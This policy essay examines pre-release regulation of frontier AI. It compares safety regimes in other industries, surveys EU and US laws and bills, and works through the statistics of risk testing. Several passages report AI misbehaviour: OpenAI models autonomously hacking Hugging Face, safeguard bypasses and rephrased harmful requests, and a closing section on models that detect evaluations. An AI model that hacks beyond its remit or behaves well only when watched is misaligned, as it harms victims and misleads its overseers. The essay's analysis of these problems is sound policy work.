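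Levy and Perl point out that no major framework for regulating AI sets a number for acceptable risk. They propose that an authority first choose an acceptable probability of failure and the conditions in which it applies, and that testers then check whether a system meets it. It is unclear whether anyone can verify such a figure for a frontier model. Choosing the figure is a separate problem and partly a political one, and HSE insisted that experts should not make the choice alone, because other people have to bear the risk.

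### What reviewers conclude for AI

Touzet and colleagues compared how nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines use risk modelling. All five combine deterministic requirements with estimates of probability, though in different proportions. Banks rely mostly on probabilities, but regulators also make them show that they could survive a severe recession. In cybersecurity, estimates based on past attacks soon go out of date because attackers adapt to new defences. Estimates of AI misuse would have the same problem.

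At the other extreme, the US Navy does not accept estimates of probability when it certifies submarines under its SUBSAFE programme, because nobody can verify them. The Navy set up the programme after the submarine *Thresher* sank with 129 people aboard in 1963. It requires verifiable evidence, such as test measurements and records of materials, that the hull will stay watertight and that the vessel could recover from flooding. The Navy has not lost a submarine certified under the programme, which is some of the best evidence for premise 3.

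For AI, Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers should model their risks, independent experts should audit the results, and regulators should compare them with limits set in advance. They also argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to prove this deterministically. Developers currently can't. An engineer can list the credible ways a reactor might lose its coolant, but nobody can list every credible accident for a model with countless uses and undiscovered abilities. The model may also find ways around a safety rule, and testers cannot directly test a permanent loss of control. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research on AI systems that can be proved safe.

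The demand for zero probability is stricter than the standards in the industries studied. Passing a deterministic test shows only that a reactor would survive certain accidents under certain assumptions, and Fukushima's designers made wrong assumptions. HSE told the public that there is no such thing as "nil risk", and even SUBSAFE promises only "maximum reasonable assurance". If regulators required a zero probability of catastrophe, they could not approve any frontier model that exists today. That would amount to a ban, which some people would welcome.

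Among the works she reviewed, Hatz found those on domestic safety rules more optimistic. They suggest that governments can adapt methods already proven in nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Their proposals include a single outside regulator with deep technical expertise, oversight during development as well as use, and agreement in advance on which incidents developers must report. This optimism should be discounted somewhat, because Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI, and someone who saw nothing useful in nuclear history would have had little reason to make any.

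The methods have rarely been applied to frontier models so far. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that most standards for managing AI risk predate these models and address narrower systems. They add that developers' emerging safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management and may even undermine it.

### Learning from accidents, and doing without them

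Accidents did much to shape the safety rules for steamboats, chemical plants and reactors. The *Sultana*, Flixborough, Piper Alpha and Three Mile Island each revealed mistakes that the country was able to correct afterwards. Premise 3 is therefore true of these industries over several decades, but less true of their early years.

The failures were also fairly familiar. Boilers burst repeatedly for a few reasons, and an inspector could find the boat at its dock. A reactor stays in one place, and HSE observed that the faults leading to a serious release would probably develop slowly, leaving operators time to act. A frontier model fits this pattern badly, because it may fail in a way nobody has seen before and copies of it can run in many places at once. Regulators can learn from reports of the smaller accidents that AI does cause, but they can learn little from them about large accidents with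 different causes. Weil's proposal to make developers pay for near misses had the same difficulty.

People who fear irreversible harm see this as a reason to regulate sooner because, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledged, gradual learning is a poor strategy when recovery would be hard. This is a good argument against waiting and supports premise 5, but it doesn't tell officials what to require. Congress had years of explosions to learn from by 1838 and still wrote a poor law. Officials trying to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened will have less evidence to work from.

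Nuclear power offers some evidence that safety rules written before a disaster could succeed. American regulators required a strong containment building around large reactors, in case an accident released radioactive material from the core, well before the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979. The building there kept in almost all of the most dangerous material. The reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine had no comparable building, and when it exploded in 1986 it contaminated large areas of Europe. The two accidents differed in other ways, including the force of the explosion, so the containment building does not explain all of the difference in contamination.

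The designers of reactor containment buildings knew what they had to contain, and a thick wall can hold back radioactive material from many kinds of accidents, including some nobody predicted. Perhaps the nearest equivalent for AI is to keep an untested model on isolated computers. That would protect the public only while the model stayed there, and most customers couldn't use it until the developer connected it to the outside world.

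## Forms of control before harm, from disclosure to bans

The five premises imply that governments should regulate AI before it does harm, but not how. Regulators of the older hazards require very different things. Under REACH, a chemical company has to submit data. The operator of an oil platform has to persuade HSE that the platform is safe, and a drug company has to wait for the FDA's permission. Someone who accepts all five premises could want any of these for AI, or a ban, but justifying a ban takes much stronger evidence than justifying a requirement to publish a report.

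### Five degrees of prior control

Rules that apply before harm differ mainly in who has to prove what, and in what happens if nobody can prove anything. On that basis there are five degrees of control:

- *Disclosure* requires a developer to publish or report facts about its model and how it manages the risks.
- A *duty to assess and reduce risk* requires it to look for dangers and take adequate precautions.
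- *Outside testing* requires it to let somebody independent examine the model.
- A *power to block* lets the government stop a release, or withdraw a model, if it can show that the model is too dangerous.
- *Licensing* forbids an activity until an authority approves it. *Prohibition* is the extreme case, in which no authority can approve it.

| Degree | Who must show what | To whom | When | What happens if they fail |
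|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer: what it tested and how it manages risk | The public or an agency | Usually by the time of release | A fine for missing or false statements |
| Duty to assess and reduce risk | The developer: that its precautions are adequate | An agency or court, often only on request | Before release and afterwards | A fine, or an order to do more |
| Outside testing | An independent tester: what the model can do | The developer, and often an agency | Usually before release | A fine for refusing the test, but a bad result may have no legal effect |
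| Power to block | The government: that the model is too dangerous | A court, if the developer objects | Before or after release | The developer may go ahead |
| Licensing | The developer: that the model is safe enough | The licensing authority | Before the activity begins | The developer may not begin |
| Prohibition | Nobody, because no evidence is enough | Nobody | At all times | Penalties for anyone who goes ahead |

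A disclosure rule lets a developer release a dangerous model as long as it reports the danger. If a company reports that its new model is good at breaking into hospital computers, it has obeyed the rule and can release the model immediately. The report may still do some good by alarming customers or legislators. A duty to reduce risk is stricter, but the developer is the first to judge whether its precautions are adequate, and a regulator who disagrees usually has to prove later that they weren't. An outside tester has less reason to be lenient, but a test only provides information unless someone is required to act on the result.

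The difference between a power to block and a licence requirement matters most when officials are slow. Suppose an agency can review 20 models a year and developers finish 30. Ten models would reach the public without a review if the agency only had a power to block, but would have to wait if every model needed a licence. American drug law moved from a power to block to a licence requirement in 1962.

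A stronger legal power doesn't guarantee a safer public. The steamboat law of 1838 required licences, but boilers kept exploding because inspectors had no definite standard to apply. The timing of a rule also matters. Requiring a licence to sell a model doesn't cover internal deployment, while a modest duty that begins during training might reveal a problem months earlier.

### Licences for high-risk systems

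In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale set out what a licence for AI might require. They argue that remedies after the fact have left many injured people with little recourse. Their proposal would in effect treat a high-risk system as unlawful until its developer had justified it. Before deployment, the developer would have to satisfy a licensing agency that the system was secure, accurate, non-discriminatory and appropriate, and that people could correct its mistakes. They take some of their benchmarks from the European Union's data protection law, which already requires organisations to show that they handle personal data lawfully.

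If the program that ranks job applicants wrongly marks down a woman, her main difficulty is normally that she has to discover this and then prove it. A licence would remove that difficulty by requiring the vendor to show how often the program makes mistakes about women and about men before any employer could use it.

The most open-ended of these tests is whether a system is "appropriate". An agency could, for example, refuse to license software that predicts from private messages which employees are likely to become pregnant, even if the software is accurate and secure. Supporters will see this power as the main advantage of licensing, since no technical improvement would make such a product acceptable, while opponents will object to officials deciding which products deserve to exist.

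The proposal suits a hiring program much better than a frontier model. An agency can ask how accurately a hiring program predicts job performance, but a general-purpose model has no single task on which to measure accuracy. The AI Now Institute raised the same difficulty about reviewing AI the way the FDA reviews drugs. Malgieri and Pasquale's tests also do little to help an agency decide how much hacking ability to allow in a model.

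### The European Union's AI Act

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, combines several degrees of control. It bans a short list of practices, including some kinds of social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and then treats them unjustifiably badly. These bans have applied since February 2025.

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess borrowers, to assess and reduce risk, keep records and make human oversight possible. Before selling a system, the provider must also complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Providers do this check themselves for most of these uses. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act and postponed them to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems such as hiring programs, and to August 2, 2028,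 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. All providers must supply certain technical documents and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act identifies mainly by training compute, must also test the models, protect them from theft, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. Several leading developers have signed a voluntary code on how to comply. They promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, but each developer writes its own criteria.

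The EU's AI Act doesn't require general-purpose models to be approved before release, but since August 2, 2026, it has let the European Commission, the EU's executive, evaluate a model and make its provider restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission is likely to use these powers after release, when a recall can't retrieve copies of an open-weight model. A provider that breaks the rules can also face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

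### The American state laws

By March 2026, lawmakers in 45 US states had introduced 1,561 bills on AI, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Three states have enacted laws specifically on frontier models.

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The largest developers must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They generally have 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state. The duty to follow the plan makes SB 53 more than a disclosure law, but each company decides what is in its plan and could make it vague enough to follow easily.

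The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. For the developer with $10 billion in the earlier example, that is 0.01% of its assets. Under the European Act, a company with annual turnover of $20 billion could face a $600 million fine. Bad publicity may worry a Californian developer more than the fine does, and a false statement about safety could be embarrassing in a later lawsuit.

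*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind this light approach. Companies have much of the expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies then check what they say. This is meant to escape the evidence dilemma by producing information that legislators can use to write later rules. The reasoning is a fair defence of disclosure as a first step but a less convincing reason to stop there, and Ziosi and her colleagues agree that SB 53 should not be the end of regulation. In September, California's governor ordered officials to explore a "kill switch" for AI.

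New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban.

Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. Mills reports that the act requires developers to publish a risk framework and undergo outside audits, and that its disclosure requirements begin on January 1, 2027. An auditor can find that a company has ignored its own plan, which the company might conceal in a published report. But confirming that a company followed its plan doesn't show that its model is safe.

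In May 2026, by contrast, Colorado repealed a broad AI law that required companies to run risk management programmes, and replaced it with a narrower one on automated decisions, which takes effect in January 2027. The other state laws may not last either. In December 2025 President Donald Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and several bills before Congress would override some of them.

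### A voluntary federal review and a sudden stop

The main federal measure on frontier models is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Under the order, agencies must develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

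This outside testing applies only to companies that agree to it. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models, but it doesn't prevent Congress from creating one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the arrangement could miss dangers if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow or the review is too short.

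The public can't easily judge whether the review works. An official confirmed on August 3 that the administration had finalised the voluntary framework but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On September 10, CBS News reported that the White House had still not published it. Keeping the hacking tests secret may be justified, since a list of them could help an attacker. The need to keep the procedure secret is less clear, and doing so invites complaints that the review favours large companies.

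On June 12, ten days after signing an order that authorised no licences, the administration imposed a licence requirement under a different law. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Mills recounts that someone had reported a way around the models' safeguards that could expose their full hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't exclude only foreigners at short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone.

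On June 26, the department let about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day. The government had kept a leading company's models from most of its customers for over two weeks, without any law written for the purpose. It acted quickly, probably faster than it could have through a court case.

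But export law is a poor substitute for a power to block. It concerns who receives a product and where they come from, while an American criminal could also do harm with a dangerous model. Other developers had no published standard for judging which weaknesses in their safeguards would bring a similar letter. The Commerce Department also acted after both models were in use, so the episode shows that officials can stop a model quickly, but not that they can find the danger before release.

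### What Congress has considered

Members of Congress have proposed controls ranging from disclosure to bans. One of the milder bills is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with others in July 2026. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the bill would require large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks and report safety incidents to the government. The very largest would also have to hire independent auditors to check them continually. The Commerce Department would license the auditors but not the models.

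The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. The sponsors' summary, as described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), emphasises audits, incident reports and risk assessments. On that description, the bill's strictest control is external testing.

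Another House bill, the American AI Security Act, would put the government in charge of testing. Introduced in September by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, it would require developers to give the NSA full access to their most powerful models before release. The agency would examine whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Mills notes that this conflicts with the administration's voluntary approach. A government tester doesn't depend on developers for fees, so it lacks a paid auditor's incentive to go easy on clients to keep their business.

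Two developments increased the pressure for stronger powers. In July, OpenAI's models autonomously hacked the AI startup Hugging Face, which OpenAI had not intended. A bipartisan bill that followed would let the Department of Homeland Security restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*) and order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of causing "catastrophic harm" (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). In September, an Anthropic researcher announced his resignation, partly because people building AI sincerely believed that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

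By then, Senate leaders were negotiating a broader bill. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that it would create a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Three days later, Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, added that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its products.

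The strictness of the duty would depend on what counted as "reasonable", which wasn't clear. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) explained that negotiators also disagreed about who should run the tests. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said that meaningful legislation would have scientists at the national laboratories test whether the most powerful models could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help people develop biological or nuclear weapons.

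A coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate to go beyond a duty that companies could interpret for themselves, with binding safety standards written by the government and compulsory independent audits. In their letter, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published on September 16 (ARI, 2026), they also asked for more examination of models before internal deployment and opposed replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

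The talks had stalled by the end of the month. Ted Cruz, the Republican committee chairman, said that the two parties had not agreed on a bill and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Trump had already suggested that he would not sign new rules because he considered existing powers adequate. Cantwell then proposed her own framework for catastrophic risks, on the same day that a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law is worth having only if it replaces the state laws.

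Anthropic has been circulating its own draft, which The News International described in October. Under the draft, independent evaluators from a government register could examine developers. The developers could pay them, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent threat would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to suspend the model. The threat would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or severe injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

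Both this draft and the "kill switch" bill contain a power to block, but the bill requires only a capability, while the draft requires an imminent threat. A kitchen knife is capable of killing somebody but is rarely an imminent threat. Because Homeland Security could act on a capability alone, it might end up with authority over nearly every frontier model. A judge applying Anthropic's draft would need evidence that a disaster was close, which may be available only after someone has begun to cause it.

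Anthropic's draft also differs from the Senate proposal in requiring the government to persuade a judge before it can block a model. In the Senate version, as Rozen reported it, the government would block the model and the company could then go to court. If the case took six weeks, the model could be off the market for that time under the Senate version but would remain available under Anthropic's. Six weeks would be long enough for copies of an open-weight model to spread beyond anyone's control.

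The draft would bar any other department or official from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. That might prevent another order like the one that interrupted Anthropic's business in June. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule, but other developers might also prefer a process with a judge and a written threshold to an order that arrives suddenly by letter.

Some proposals go as far as prohibition. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a draft bill that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, published on December 4, 2026, would ban the most dangerous AI systems outright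 and require independent safety testing before anyone used or deployed other dangerous ones. The testing requirement seems to cover use by a developer's own staff, because it mentions use as well as deployment.

None of these federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, including one that would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that Congress doesn't pass before its session ends in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

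| Law or proposal | Strictest control on a model | Who could stop a release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Power to block | European Commission, probably after release | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Duty to assess and reduce risk | National authorities, usually after sale | Duties begin December 2027 or August 2028 |
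| California SB 53 | Duty to follow the developer's own plan | Nobody | In effect |
| New York RAISE Act | Duty to follow the developer's own plan | Nobody | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Outside audits | Nobody | First duties begin January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary outside testing | Nobody | Framework complete in August, still secret on September 10 |
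| FRONTIER Act | Outside audits | Reports differ | Not law |
| Senate talks | Power to block | The government, subject to challenge in court | No agreed bill |
| Anthropic's draft | Power to block | A federal judge | Draft |
| Future of Life Institute's draft | Prohibition of the most dangerous systems | The law itself, for banned systems | Draft |

The American laws in this table are all called regulation before harm, but none gives anyone the power to stop a release. They mostly require companies to describe their own precautions. California's frontier AI law is closer to the 1906 Act, which mainly required honest labels, than to today's FDA rules.

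China probably has the closest thing to AI licensing now in force. Since 2023, companies there have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, officials can keep a service off the market by withholding registration. But much of the assessment concerns politically sensitive content, and few supporters of AI safety rules elsewhere would share the aim of controlling it.

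### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a large developer has a new model with a moderate ability to hack. In tests on 100 practice networks, it broke into most of those with outdated software and none of the well-defended ones. The developer estimates that if it releases the model, criminals will use it for 2,000 extra break-ins a year, with losses averaging $150,000 each and totaling $300 million. No single attack would cost more than a few million dollars.

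In California, the developer could release the model immediately. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Two thousand ordinary burglaries by people using the model wouldn't qualify. The developer would still have to publish its report on the model, but could leave out the $300 million.

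Anthropic's draft would lead to the same result, because an evaluator would have no billion-dollar threat to report. Government lawyers might reach $1.2 billion by adding up four years of losses, but they would struggle to argue that a loss of that size was imminent. Since nobody else could suspend the model, it would stay on the market while the losses grew.

The outcome could be different in Europe. The AI Act sets no minimum loss in euros, and the voluntary code lists offensive hacking among the risks that developers should assess. Someone could argue that many small thefts are not a "systemic" risk. If the Commission disagreed, the developer would have to reduce the danger, perhaps by offering the model's hacking skills only to security firms whose identity it had checked. The developer could release the model without waiting for permission, but would risk a fine or an order to withdraw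 it.

Suppose the tests also reveal a 2% chance that, within a year, somebody will direct the model at a payment network and it will disable the network unsupervised, causing $5 billion in damage. The expected loss is $100 million, a third of the loss from the small break-ins, but this risk changes the legal position much more. California would require the developer to assess the danger under the developer's own plan and publish a summary. If the plan allowed a 2% risk, the developer could still go ahead. Under Anthropic's draft, the loss would now be large enough, and the case would depend on whether a judge considered a 2% chance within a year "imminent". In Europe, the developer could hardly deny that the risk was systemic.

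In both versions of the example, a licence requirement would mean that the developer had to persuade an authority to approve the model before releasing it. The authority could consider the $300 million as well as the rare disaster, and might approve the model only for security firms.

Without a licensing requirement, American law could leave small break-ins committed with AI largely unaddressed. They would be too small to fall under rules about catastrophe, and victims who couldn't tell which model a burglar had used would have little chance of suing its developer.

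## Whether the risk can be measured before release

The developer in the last example estimated that its model would lead to 2,000 extra break-ins a year and had a 2% chance of causing a payment network to be disabled. Real developers rarely publish figures like these, and it is doubtful whether anyone could calculate them reliably. The first half of premise 4 is that people can assess the danger of an AI model, and rules that apply before release require them to do so before the public has used it.

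### How developers assess a model now

A developer starts with *capability evaluations*, which test what a model can do. These include sets of questions with known answers and practical tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing code to exploit it. A realistic biology test could be dangerous, so testers look at how much the model helps people with a safer task. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, participants had 16 hours for a task involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. According to extracts in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, but no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

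*Alignment evaluations* test whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers this a much harder scientific problem than testing what a model can do.

The developer then compares the results with thresholds that trigger safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the previous version, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It gave the public a version with filters that block dangerous requests and limited the less restricted version to vetted users.

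Such thresholds commit a company in advance to acting on a bad result, but they are written in words, so somebody has to judge whether a set of scores meets them. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these documents at length, agreed that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2, but he called such decisions "a function of vibes" and complained that nobody outside the company could tell what score would have been high enough.

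Finally, the developer makes an overall judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases this judgement on claims that various failures are "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" or "very unlikely". The company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model from "very low" to "low". It did so because it had become less certain after some incidents during cybersecurity tests, as the system card explains, and not because it had measured an increase in danger.

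Words like "unlikely" are hard to combine into an overall estimate of risk. A report might say that a disaster would happen only if three independent safeguards all failed, and that each failure is "unlikely". If "unlikely" means 5%, the chance of disaster is about 1 in 8,000. If it means 30%, the chance is about 1 in 37. Two readers could both accept the report and still differ about the risk by a factor of more than 200.

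Outsiders have also disputed the judgements themselves. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 case that the risk from AI automating research and development was very low. It did not think the evidence adequately supported that conclusion (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). By August, Anthropic's best tests of models' ability to automate this work had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A test saturates when models score too close to full marks for it to show how much better one is than another.

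### From an ability to a risk

Safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, as Ziosi and colleagues explain. A capability evaluation measures neither. To estimate the yearly loss from AI-assisted hacking, for instance, an analyst would need something like

expected loss = *A* × *s* × *L*,

where *A* is the number of attacks attempted in a year, *s* the chance that each succeeds, and *L* the average loss from a success. A test on practice networks gives some idea of *s*. It reveals nothing about how many criminals will want to use the model or whether their victims keep backups.

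Criminals hacked computers before the model existed, so the model does not cause the full loss. Its *marginal risk* is the expected loss with the model minus the expected loss without it. Calculating this requires a baseline, an assumption about what the world would be like without the model, and the result can change completely with the baseline. The table extends the example of the hacking model, assuming 12,000 break-ins a year after the release, at $150,000 each.

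| Baseline | Break-ins without the model | Extra break-ins | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals have no AI | 7,000 | 5,000 | $750 million |
| Criminals have the models already on the market | 10,000 | 2,000 | $300 million |
| A rival is about to release an equally capable model | 12,000 | 0 | Nothing |

A legislator deciding how much to spend on controlling AI as a whole should look at the top row. The middle row is more useful to an official deciding whether to allow this one release, because blocking it would leave the other models on the market.

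The bottom row suits developers best. If five companies are about to release similar models, each can truthfully report that its own model adds no danger, even though the five together add 2,000 break-ins. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This policy is reasonable for one company, but a regulator who accepted the same argument from every company would never restrict any of them.

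Comparing each model only with its predecessor causes a similar problem, because small increases compound. If ten releases each raised the number of break-ins by 10%, the total would be 2.6 times as high, though no single increase would look alarming. In Anthropic's biology exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work would take 15 working days without Mythos 5.2. The equivalent figure for Opus 5.5, a slightly earlier model, was 8.4 days. The estimated help from Mythos 5.2 is therefore 15 days compared with having neither model, but less than seven compared with Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz thought this increase was too small to matter much, but he was not convinced that the method would catch a decisive increase in advance.

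### How many trials it takes

An alternative is to skip the causes and count failures, as Tutt proposed for self-driving cars. Each trial might be a request that the model should refuse, and a failure is an occasion when it complies. If the true failure rate is *d* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is

(1 − *d*)^*n*.

For 95% confidence that the rate is below *d*, testers need enough trials that a model failing at that rate would have only a 5% chance of a perfect record. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

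*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *d*) ≈ 3/*d*,

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small *d*, ln(1 − *d*) is about −*d*. The table shows what this means if each trial is a ten-minute task that costs $10, and 1,000 copies of the model work at once.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials, with no failures | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 minutes | $3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5 hours | $300,000 |
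| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 3 weeks | $30 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 57 years | $30 billion |

Testers can easily run enough trials of an AI system to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. This is harder with drugs and cars, since nobody can run a thousand copies of a patient. Repeated trials can't feasibly establish the one-in-a-billion rate that aviation officials ask of airliner systems. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 to about 47,000.

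Small tests prove much less than they seem to. A model that fails all 40 exercises in a hacking test could still succeed at about 7% of similar exercises. That rate would be high enough to be useful to a criminal who can try the model on a thousand companies.

### When trials do not resemble real use

The calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of what will happen after release. A drug company can roughly satisfy this condition by recruiting patients like those who will take the drug. An AI developer has more trouble, even with honest users, because small differences in wording can change a model's response. Levy and Perl cite research by Stanovsky and others in which minor changes to the format of a harmful request that kept its meaning switched leading models between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time.

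If one phrasing in a million gets past a model's safeguards, random trials will probably miss it, but an attacker will search for it and then use it every time. The British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way, though the time its testers needed to find a general way around a model's safeguards rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. That is progress, and the time needed is probably a better measure of resistance to attack than a failure rate. But estimating the probability of harm also requires knowing how many attackers will persist for that long.

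People also find new uses for models. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse of frontier models remain immature, and that most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically. Earlier test results may no longer apply once customers alter a model, and the developer of an open-weight model may never learn of the changes.

Levy and Perl try to address these difficulties by certifying a system only for the conditions a public authority has set. The worked example in their framework, published in April 2026, is a car's emergency braking camera, which must recognise pedestrians despite glare, a scratched lens or electronic noise.

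The testers take a photograph that the system classifies correctly, make many slightly altered copies, and record how confident the system is in its highest-scoring wrong answer for each copy. They fit a bell curve to these scores and use it to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. They average the results over many photographs and add a margin for error. Because the curve extends beyond the observed scores, the testers can estimate the rate of failures too rare to have appeared in the tests.

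The estimate therefore depends on the bell curve being accurate far out in its tail. When researchers applied the method to language models given text with typing errors, the scores often didn't fit such a curve, and Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee then fails. The estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values. An error of 0.17 points is impressively small for most purposes, but it is 1.7 million times the one-in-a-billion rate that Levy and Perl use for the camera.

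The margin for error is a bigger obstacle. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far the average of a sample is likely to be from the true average. For 99% confidence and a margin of one in a billion, the inequality requires

*n* = ln(100) / (2 × (10^−9)^2) ≈ 2.3 × 10^18

photographs, or more than two billion billion. Their method may be useful for less demanding targets, but it does not avoid the problem of rare failures.

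The certificate also does not cover attackers, unfair treatment of different groups, or conditions outside the stated range. The developer must renew it after a significant update. The public still has to decide how many failures are tolerable. Levy and Perl compare this to choosing a speed limit, which accepts some deaths in exchange for faster travel. They want the authority to make the choice openly before testing begins, but do not prescribe how. For a frontier model, the authority would also have to define a failure and list the conditions of use, which is much harder than for a camera that detects pedestrians.

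### Models that notice the tests

An AI model, unlike a boiler, may behave differently when it is being inspected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one British government test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model that suspects it is being tested is no less safe if it would behave well anyway, but testers can't easily tell whether it would. Suppose a model behaves well in all 10,000 trials. By the rule above, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 3,300. But if it suspected a test in 96% of the trials and always behaves well when it does, only the other 400 are informative. They show only that its failure rate when it doesn't suspect a test is probably below about 1 in 130.

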